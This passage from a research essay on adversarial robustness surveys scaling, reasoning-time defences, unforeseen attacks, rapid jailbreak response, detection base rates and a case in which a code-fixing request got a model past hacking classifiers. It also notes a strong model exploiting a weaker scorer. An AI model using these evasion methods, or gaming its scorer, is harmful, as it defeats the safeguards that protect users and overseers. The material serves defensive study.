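| Gradient search | 20-fold | 99% | 73% |
| A second model that rewrites the prompt | 2.5-fold | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 2.8-fold | 99% | 94% |

Most of the 20-fold rise in compute comes from running a bigger model, since the larger model is about 15 times the size of the smaller one and this attack runs its target more than a hundred times per step. The success rates are more informative. They show that size gave some protection against this compute-heavy attack and very little against the attacks that need little compute.

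An attacker can also avoid the extra work of attacking a large model by developing the attack on a small one. Strings optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on 15% of requests when the researchers tried them on a newer model with 8 billion parameters. Further optimisation on the small model didn't raise that figure much, so the larger model kept some advantage.

Later training can make a model less robust without changing its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its development. Jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example answers. The success rate rose to 67% after it had learned from people's preferences, and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These last two stages are meant to make a model more useful.

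### A ceiling for images

Researchers can measure robustness more precisely on images, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this to forecast how far scale could go. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, then fitted the loss to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

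where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow. The last one, $E$, remains however much anyone spends.

They used the formula to choose an efficient combination of network size and data, and their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.7%, three percentage points above the previous record. The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

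To find out why there was a ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test images on which attacks had fooled their best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The team classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the image now seemed to show something else. Removing those images raised the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

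Part of the ceiling therefore comes from the test. On such small pictures, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 is enough to alter what some of them show, just as larger changes turned one handwritten digit into another. The agreement between the two figures near 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because one depends on three people and the other on extending a curve far beyond the data. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against attacks designed to fool them.

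The CIFAR-10 record has since risen by less than two points. Scale made more difference on ImageNet's larger photographs. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 project that trained a network with a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The network reached 71% robust accuracy under a limit of 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work.

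### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI studied the use of computation after training, while a model is answering. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They did no adversarial training for these tests and varied only how long the models reasoned.

Most of the tasks had one clearly correct answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker could fill with anything to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Some attacks filled the block with examples of that answer. Others came from a language model that tried up to 25 times and learned from each failure. For a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate of attacks usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same pattern held for attacks that planted instructions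 in a web page.

The gains were smaller when people attacked the model's real content policies. Forty red-teamers, who did not know how long the model was set to reason, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between all averaged around 16 attempts.

Longer reasoning helped less, or not at all, in several other cases:

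- **Unclear rules.** An attacker could reword a harmful request until it was debatable whether answering broke any policy. More thought doesn't settle a question that the policy leaves open.
- **Direct access to the model's internals.** Some attackers could insert optimised numbers in place of words. Longer reasoning made these attacks less successful on nearly all tasks, but they still worked nearly every time if the attacker could insert enough unrestricted numbers.
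- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** One prompt persuaded o1-mini to think less, which made it easier to fool. Unusually long reasoning was also a bad sign, because the model had sometimes become stuck in an unproductive loop.

Extra reasoning also helped little against altered photographs, reducing their success rate from 46% to 39%. Earlier, FAR.AI's attack on the Go program KataGo had still worked when KataGo searched through as many as 10 million steps before each move.

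#### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models. They controlled the length of reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or, if the model stopped early, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

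The results resembled OpenAI's when the researchers judged only final answers. QwQ-32B ignored 35% of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The trend reversed when the researchers counted an attack as successful if the unwanted text appeared anywhere in the reasoning. Another model's score on planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

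Longer text gives a model more chances to leak information, just as repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. If every token carries at least a 0.01% risk of a leak, the chance of a leak is at least about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In practice, the risk per token may not stay above a fixed minimum, since a model may become safer once it has recognised an attack. Even then, continuing the text can't remove leaks that have already occurred.

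How much a lapse in the reasoning matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer contains. Someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants the model to act on them. In that case, Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a lapse in the reasoning may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning helps protect passwords, but not completely. In a 2025 competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models also use tools while they reason, so a lapse can have consequences before the model gives a final answer. In a simulation of this, one model's resistance to unsafe tool use fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew longer.

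#### Why some models gain more

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why reasoning had helped so little against altered images. They proposed that extra computation helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. A model that has never learned to interpret such images can't apply a rule to them, however long it reasons.

One study compared three versions of a model that answers questions about pictures. The attacker altered the picture to get a particular wrong answer, while the prompt told the model to trust an accurate written description instead. Repeating that instruction was a crude way to use more computation.

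| Earlier adversarial training | Attack steps needed without the instruction | Attack steps needed with the instruction given five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra text made the attack take two and a half times as long against the most robust version but barely slowed it against the least robust. Because this text only repeated an instruction, McDonald and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning on 200 altered photographs. The three versions, in the table's order, gained 13, 19 and 22 correct answers, which are too similar to prove much. A test on a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model is more convincing, because thousands of tokens of reasoning did little to help it until the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

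The three studies of reasoning conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a clear rule to an input that it has read correctly. For example, it can work out that an email contains orders and that its instructions forbid it to obey them. But if altered pixels make the model mistake a weevil for another insect, its reasoning will start from that mistake. The reversal that Wu and colleagues found involves a different kind of attack, in which the reasoning itself leaks information or triggers an action. With longer reasoning, a model could therefore give safer final answers but leak more information in the reasoning itself.

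### Whose costs grow faster

A defence against well-resourced adversaries has to raise their costs faster than its own. Suppose that a defender who spends $D$ forces the attacker to spend

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

To make attacks ten times more expensive, the defender must then spend $10^{1/s}$ times as much. That is a hundred times as much if $s$ is 0.5, ten times if $s$ is 1, and about three times if $s$ is 2. Encryption favors the defender far more than any of these values would, because each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try and adds almost no work for the user.

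Howe and colleagues measured this slope for adversarially trained spam filters and found it was below 1 at every model size they studied, so if both sides doubled their compute, the attacker gained an advantage. The slope was even lower for attacks that differed from those in training. However, the same amount of defence compute gave larger models more protection. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Nobody has shown that the trend continues at the size of today's leading models, which are far larger than the ones in the study.

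The slope also doesn't account for how often each side must repeat its work. A developer does adversarial training once, and it protects every copy of the model. An attacker who needs a new string for every spam email has to find one each time. This favours the defender, but a reusable jailbreak removes that advantage.

The costs of longer reasoning are less favourable, because the developer pays for it on every request and nearly all requests are honest. Slowing down a hundred attackers could mean paying for twice as much reasoning on a million requests. Zaremba and colleagues point out that developers can reserve longer reasoning for high-stakes decisions. Longer reasoning also raises costs for some attackers. Someone trying to jailbreak a paid service has to make more attempts and pay more for each, but when an attacker plants instructions on a web page, the user pays for the reasoning.

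#### Stronger models also attack

Every comparison of model sizes described here kept the attack method fixed, but progress in AI also gives attackers better tools. If a new model takes ten times as many attempts to break as the last one, but an attacker who uses the new model needs only a fifth as many attempts as before, the real gain is twofold. A test with the old attack method would overstate that gain by a factor of five.

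FAR.AI predicted in 2023 that very capable systems might find more creative attacks than people do. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since outperformed human red-teamers on some prompt injections. The same ability also helps defenders. GPT-5.6, for example, benefited from training on GPT-Red's attacks. A developer can use its newest model for red-teaming before anyone outside can attack with it, but this advantage lasts only until others have an equally good model, and it doesn't protect older systems that are still in use.

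If the adversary is itself an AI system under training, its ability grows automatically. The essay's main concern is this case, in which a powerful model learns from a weaker one that scores its behaviour. Making the powerful model more capable gives it more ways to exploit the scorer, which becomes more robust only if somebody improves it too.

General ability does not seem to determine how robust a model is either, since FAR.AI's jailbreak prices differed more than a hundredfold between leading models on sale at the same time.

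Canale has proposed a fairer test of whether scale helps. Evaluators would attack each model twice, once with a fixed attacker and once with an attacker that scales with the target, such as a model of the same size and family. A fixed attacker may find a smaller share of a stronger model's failures, and comparing the two results would show how much of the apparent progress comes from these missed failures. His 2026 measurements used only fixed tests, so the exponent of 0.60 describes the resources needed to keep out an attacker who never improves.

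## Attacks that nobody anticipated

Adversarial training protects a model best against attacks like those its developers could produce, and making the model larger or letting it reason for longer does not reliably change that. Attackers therefore have good reason to try different kinds of attacks. For example, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that online advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. A defender can prepare for unfamiliar attacks, or accept that some will succeed and try to repair the system quickly.

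### Trained on one set of attacks, tested on another

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines the problem mathematically. For each input $x$, the defender trains against a set $S(x)$ of altered inputs, and the attacker later chooses from a set $T(x)$. If $T$ lies inside $S$, the defender has foreseen the attack, and a model that does well on the worst input in $S$ does at least as well on the worst input in $T$. The attack is unforeseen if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more.

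Write $R_S(f)$ for the average loss of a model $f$ when the attacker picks the worst input in $S$, and $R_T(f)$ for the same average with $T$. The defender can measure only $\hat{R}_S(f)$, the result on the training examples. The difference between that figure and the loss the attacker will actually cause has two parts:

$$R_T(f)-\hat{R}_S(f)=\underbrace{R_T(f)-R_S(f)}_{\text{new kinds of attack}}+\underbrace{R_S(f)-\hat{R}_S(f)}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

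Collecting more training examples shrinks the second part but need not affect the first, which can be very large. Dai and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs to withstand changes to pixel colours with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. It classified 67% of test images correctly under that attack, but fewer than 1% when the attacker could also warp the image slightly by shifting pixels.

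To find out what controls the first part, they split a network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier that reads the list. The variation of $h$ is how far apart an attacker can push those numbers, on average:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\right]$$

If a change of one unit in the features can change the classifier's output by at most $\sigma$, and a change of one unit in the output can change the loss by at most $\rho$, then

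$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The proof starts with the unaltered image, which belongs to $S$, so the worst loss over $S$ is at least the loss on that image. On average, the features of the worst image in $T$ are at most $V(h,T)$ from those of the unaltered image, and a change of that size can raise the loss by at most $\rho\sigma V(h,T)$.

The defender doesn't know $T$, so they can't measure $V(h,T)$. The bound is useful only if some rule converts variation over the known attacks into a limit on variation over the unknown ones. Dai and colleagues call such a rule an expansion function, meaning an increasing function $s$ that shrinks to zero as its input does and satisfies $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor the training method might produce. For a linear feature extractor, doubling the permitted size of a change exactly doubles the variation, so $s(v)=2v$ works.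 Dai and colleagues proved that a proportional rule also exists when the attacker switches to a different way of measuring size, as long as the extractor doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others.

#### Why there is no guarantee against everything

Now suppose the defender trains only on unaltered images, so $S(x)$ contains only $x$. The variation over $S$ is then zero for every network, because there is no second image to compare with $x$. The variation over $T$ may still be large, so no expansion function exists.

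Adding more attacks to $S$ does not solve this on its own. If networks could take any form, the output of one might stay the same under every change in $S$ and then shift drastically under the first change outside it. That network would perform the same on the defender's data as one that resists every attack. To rule it out, the defender has to assume something about the networks that training tends to produce, or about the attacks that people will invent.

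The attacker's set $T(x)$ also needs some limit, because a large enough change alters the right answer too.

### Penalising variation

The theory suggests a change to adversarial training. For each example, Dai and colleagues minimise

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert$$

The first term is the ordinary worst-case loss. The second is a penalty on variation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The defender can calculate this penalty because it involves only the known attacks. In the main experiments, $h$ was the whole network, so the penalty applied to its class scores.

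| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under the attack used in training | If the attacker can also warp the image | If the attacker can choose among all attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| The same, with the penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| Each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
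| The same, with the penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The penalty hardly affected robustness to the familiar attack but greatly improved robustness to warping, although neither network had trained on warped images. It also made the networks less accurate on unaltered images, by as much as 13 percentage points for a larger network. An accuracy of about 12% is still very poor for a ten-class task.

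Dai and colleagues also looked for an expansion function in real networks, which are not linear. For each of two kinds of training attack, they measured 315 snapshots of networks and compared variation over the known attack with variation over a wider one. A straight line with a fairly small slope bounded all the points. This is encouraging, but both the known and the wider attacks only changed pixels within set limits. Nobody has shown that a similar line exists for every attack a person might think of. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound can be too loose to predict the loss under a new attack.

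### A benchmark of unfamiliar attacks

In 2019, Kang, Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to test defences against unanticipated attacks. They asked developers not to train on its six attacks, so that a good score would show an ability to generalise. One attack limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The others warp the image, alter it in the compressed form that JPEG files use, or cover parts of it with fog, snow or a striped texture.

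These attacks search for the worst case, whereas earlier tests added random bad weather to photographs. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes to mislead the classifier. Light snow chosen this way did more harm than heavy random snow.

#### Comparing snow with pixel changes

No amount of snow is obviously equivalent to a change of 8/255 per pixel value. Every defence looks good if the snow is too light and useless if it is too heavy. One network seemed to resist warping, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers increased the distortion.

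Kang and colleagues therefore measured each attack by how hard it is to defend against when the defender knows about it. They trained networks against each attack at many strengths and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached at each distortion size. The smallest distortion they considered was one that these networks could handle almost as well as unaltered images. The largest was one that pushed accuracy below 25% or began to confuse people. Within that range, they chose six sizes per attack so that the difficulty roughly matched that of six limits on pixel changes. A defence's score against an attack $A$ is

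$$100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the defence at size }\epsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy of networks trained against }A\text{ at size }\epsilon_k}$$

A score near 100 means the defence does about as well against an unfamiliar attack as it would have if trained on it. The overall result is the average over the six attacks.

The team trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the results of training against increasingly large changes to each pixel value.

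| Largest change per pixel value in training | Score against capped pixel changes | Average score against the six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against capped pixel changes also helped with unfamiliar attacks, up to a point. Past that point, the networks became better at resisting the attack they trained on but worse at resisting the others, so a developer who looked only at the middle column would have chosen the wrong network. Training against changes of limited Euclidean length transferred better, but its best average, 50.7, is only about half of what training on the attacks themselves achieves.

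#### The larger version

Kaufmann, Kang, Mazeika and colleagues published an expanded version under the same title in 2023. Eight of its 19 attacks make up the main test, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and blocks of blurred pixels. The scoring is simpler because it averages a classifier's accuracy over those eight attacks at a fixed medium strength.

A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 1.6%. Training it against capped pixel changes raised the score to 10.0%, and training it against changes of limited Euclidean length raised it to 13.9%. Some modern networks did better without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, for example, scored 19.2%, even though capped pixel changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Robustness to capped pixel changes, the field's most common attack, is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a relatively good score against these other attacks.

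The best result was 27.7%, by DINOv2, a large network pre-trained on images without labels. This score and the others in the main test may be too high, because all the attacks in that test use the basic gradient search. In a separate check that capped pixel changes, the basic search left DINOv2 with 15% accuracy, but a stronger combination of attacks cut this to zero.

On multiple-choice questions, people correctly identified 91% of the attacked images and 95% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore mostly left the right answer unchanged, as a fair test requires.

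### Training against whatever people cannot see

A penalty on variation relies on an assumption about networks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) instead assumes that attackers will choose changes people don't notice. Training against every such change would cover recolouring, warping and many other attacks, including some that nobody has described.

This requires a measure of how different two images look to a person. Laidlaw and colleagues used one that compares how a neural network reacts to them. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of the network's internal signals for image $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates, the distance is

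$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert$$

Paid online workers then looked at pairs of images, each for one second, and reported whether they saw a difference. The average distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Perceptual adversarial training uses the same min-max problem as ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker may make any change that keeps $d$ below a limit.

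Laidlaw and colleagues tested the classifier on ImageNet-100 with five attacks it was not trained on: pixel changes within each of the two usual limits, warping, recolouring and changes to the compressed image. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under all five attacks | Under the strongest perceptual attack |
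|---|---|---|---|
| Capped pixel changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Limited Euclidean length | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The method works because these attacks have similar perceptual distances when they are equally noticeable, even though the sizes of their pixel changes differ enormously. In Dai and colleagues' terms, it makes $S$ broad enough to mostly contain many attacks that would otherwise have been unforeseen.

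But the last column shows that the network had little protection within that broader set. Training used a quick, approximate search, and a more thorough search over the same kind of change fooled the network on nearly every image. Adding the variation penalty raised accuracy under this attack from 9.8% to 30.8% on CIFAR-10.

The learned distance also only approximates human vision, so an attacker may find images where the two differ. Hendrycks and Mazeika's goal also covers changes that people can see. In the original tests, perceptual training beat training on Euclidean length by about 15 points on average over the attacks that each network had not trained on. Its advantage nearly vanished when Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on their own attacks, many of which are plainly visible. It scored 26.2%, while the best network trained on an ordinary limit scored 25.0% in the paper's detailed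 results and 22.6% in its main text.

### A list of attacks that keeps growing

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that research should move beyond single types of attack, and they distinguish several easily confused goals.

| Goal | Attacks the defender knows | Attacks the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to many known attacks | Several | The same ones |
| Robustness to unforeseen attacks | One or more | At least some that the defender doesn't know |
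| Continual adaptive robustness | A list that grows over time | A list that also grows, perhaps sooner |

Even the first goal is hard, because training on several attacks at once usually gives less protection against each one than training on it alone, and takes longer with every attack added. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the most damaging of four known attacks each time, it withstood all four on 21% of images. Perceptual training reached 28% in a quarter of the time, without using any of the four. An attacker may also apply several changes to the same image in sequence, which is harder to defend against than the most effective single change.

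The last goal is the most realistic, because developers can update a system after releasing it. If researchers publish a new attack, both sides learn of it together. If a security team finds it first, the defender can start on a repair before attackers know of it, but if a criminal finds it first, the defender may not know for months. If both sides learn of an attack at time $t$ and the defender needs time $\Delta$ to repair the model, the attacker can exploit the old model from $t$ to $t+\Delta$. A slightly weaker defence that takes an hour to update may therefore be better than a stronger one that takes a month.

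### Language-model filters on unfamiliar data

Text has no counterpart to a pixel limit, so researchers usually test generalisation by withholding part of their data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this for classifiers that use a language model's internal signals to detect prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests. It used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. In the usual test, the classifier trains on some prompts from every dataset and is tested on other prompts from the same datasets. In the stricter test, it trains on 17 datasets and is tested on the remaining one.

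The usual test overstated the classifiers' performance on a standard measure, the chance that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models. On individual datasets, the difference in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points.

Much of the gap seems to come from shortcuts. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only harmless questions, a classifier can score well by learning to recognise the dataset, perhaps from its formatting. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Between 28% and 44% of the features that mattered most for spotting attacks depended on the dataset in this way.

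A withheld dataset may contain familiar tricks in a new format, so a new kind of attack could do more damage than these figures suggest. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, cites evidence that several detectors in commercial use fail on indirect attacks, which place the instructions inside a document instead of the user's message. The study's method is to freeze a detector's threshold, change the kind of attack, and measure how confident the detector is about the attacks it misses. Confident misses are worse than hesitant ones because nobody will think to review them.

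Some protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in tests that OpenAI had kept out of its training. But the adaptive attacks on 12 published defences show that defences can fail when someone deliberately looks for unfamiliar attacks.

### Learning from the first few successes

If unfamiliar attacks will sometimes work, the speed of repair becomes important. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how much a developer can learn from a single example of a new jailbreak. Their best method works as follows:

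1. The developer discovers, after the model has answered, that a prompt was a jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and applies the same strategy to other harmful requests. The researchers asked for 1,000 such variants per strategy.
3. The developer retrains a filter on the original prompt, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. The filter checks each prompt before the main model sees it.
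4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold so that, on the training data, the system refuses no more often than before.

The researchers tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. After one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. They also tested altered versions that were new to the filter, such as a request in Morse code when the earlier examples had used other codes. The success rate of these fell by a factor of more than 15.

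The variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks from both tests succeeded 12% of the time on average. Training on the full set of variants reduced this to about 1.3%. Some variants were useless. For example, one intended as a request for bomb-making instructions was instead a question about how to build a device for warning the neighbours in an emergency. Even so, the number of variants mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them.

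A simpler method used text patterns written to match each jailbreak. It also did well on attacks of the same kind, but its effectiveness fell much more on altered versions, probably because a small change in wording can stop a pattern from matching.

Peng and colleagues call the altered versions "out-of-distribution", but all of them belong to the same six strategies. They did not test the filter on unrelated jailbreaks, so the experiment provides no evidence that learning about one strategy protects against another. The attackers also did not adapt to the new filter. The researchers warn that people who know how the method works may be able to design attacks that get around it.

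The harmless prompts used in training and testing also came from the same collection of conversations. The filter may therefore refuse other kinds of harmless requests more often than the small measured increase suggests.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers that check each conversation and block requests for dangerous help with hacking.

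Anthropic had expected some jailbreaks, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. An attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before release. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

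Amazon researchers then found a narrower bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Such an attack is hard to anticipate or block because programmers make similar requests every day.

#### The order and the dispute

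After learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on both models on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals from accessing them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

The government cited its national security authorities. The rest of what is reported here about its reasoning comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details, that the company had by then received only verbal evidence, and that officials appeared to believe they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

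Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It said no company could currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

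Anthropic's later tests support its claim about the harm. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. An attacker therefore gained very little from this bypass.

There is still an argument for caution. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards separate Fable 5 from those abilities. When someone finds a small gap in those safeguards within days of release, officials cannot immediately tell whether there is a larger one. The disagreement is partly about what to do until they can. Suspending a model that turns out to be safe harms its users, but leaving a dangerous one available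 could do much more harm.

#### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

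The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. The fix therefore blocks almost nothing that attackers could not get elsewhere. It is useful because it makes it harder for them to use the same method to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

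The 99% figure covers one specific technique. It does not measure how well the classifier handles unrelated jailbreaks or altered versions of that technique. Peng and colleagues found a much smaller improvement against the altered versions. The following month, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but its tests left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed scoring new jailbreaks by severity. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can obtain it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion, which was the main point of Anthropic's objection. An agreed scale could help a government decide more quickly whether to act, although early scores may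 be wrong because nobody yet knows everything a new jailbreak can do.

### When the first failure cannot be undone

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response suits harms that build up gradually. For example, a spammer who gets past a filter sends spam until the developer repairs the filter. A repair that takes one day instead of 18 reduces the damage by about 94%.

A single irreversible disaster follows a different rule. Suppose that, while a new jailbreak works, people use it to cause such a disaster at an average rate of once every ten days. If the repair takes $\tau$ days, the chance that the disaster comes first is

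$$1-e^{-\tau/10}$$

The chance of a disaster is 83% if the jailbreak takes 18 days to repair, 10% if it takes one day and 0.4% if it takes one hour. These figures use an invented rate, and a real one would probably be far lower. But whatever the rate, faster repair reduces the risk from each jailbreak without removing it, and the risks add up. With 20 such jailbreaks in a year, each repaired in a day, the chance of at least one disaster would be 86%.

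The time to repair also starts when an attacker first uses the jailbreak, so it includes the time before the developer hears about it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to study attacks and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Both measures shorten the delay if there is something to notice, and they are more likely to help if attackers experiment openly or try a new trick on minor requests first, since the developer may then see it before anyone uses it for something serious.

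A careful attacker who needs only one success has no reason to give the developer any warning. They could develop the jailbreak on a similar model that runs on private computers, then use it once. The developer would first see the jailbreak in the attack that caused the harm, and retraining the filter then would not recover a stolen file or make someone forget how to build a weapon.

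## Detecting adversarial inputs

A developer can repair a weakness only after noticing that someone has used it. For images, detection is only slightly easier than robustness, even though a detector need not find the right answer. Language-model developers have gained more from detection, partly because they can watch what an attacker does over many attempts.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. Its catch rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

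Suppose that one input in 100,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Ten million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags about 10,000 harmless inputs, or about 100 false alarms for each true one. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, $c$ is the catch rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged input is an attack is

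$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}$$

In the example, about 1% of alarms are true. Catching every attack would barely raise that share. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

False positives also accumulate within a conversation. If the detector has an independent 0.1% chance of flagging each message in a harmless 50-message conversation, it will interrupt about 5% of such conversations.

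A second check on flagged inputs can help a great deal. Each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by $c/f$, which is 990 here, so the first flag raises them from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 100. A second flag from an equally good detector with independent errors would raise them to nearly 10 to 1. Real detectors share some mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice.

This arithmetic treats the catch rate as fixed, but attackers can choose inputs that the detector is likely to miss.

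### How ten detectors failed

By 2017, many attempts to classify adversarial images correctly had failed, so researchers had turned to detecting them. They assumed that adversarial images differ from natural ones in ways a detector could learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors and got past all of them.

An attacker who knows about a detector can treat it as one more condition. If $g$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold, the attacker looks for an input $x'$ in the permitted set $C(x)$ such that

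$$f(x')\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad g(x')<\tau$$

A detector helps only if inputs that fool the model and also evade the detector are rare or hard to find. Carlini and Wagner found that many of the defences they tested failed even against attackers who did not know which one they faced. They concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs were not. Text filters have since failed similarly against adaptive attackers.

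### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

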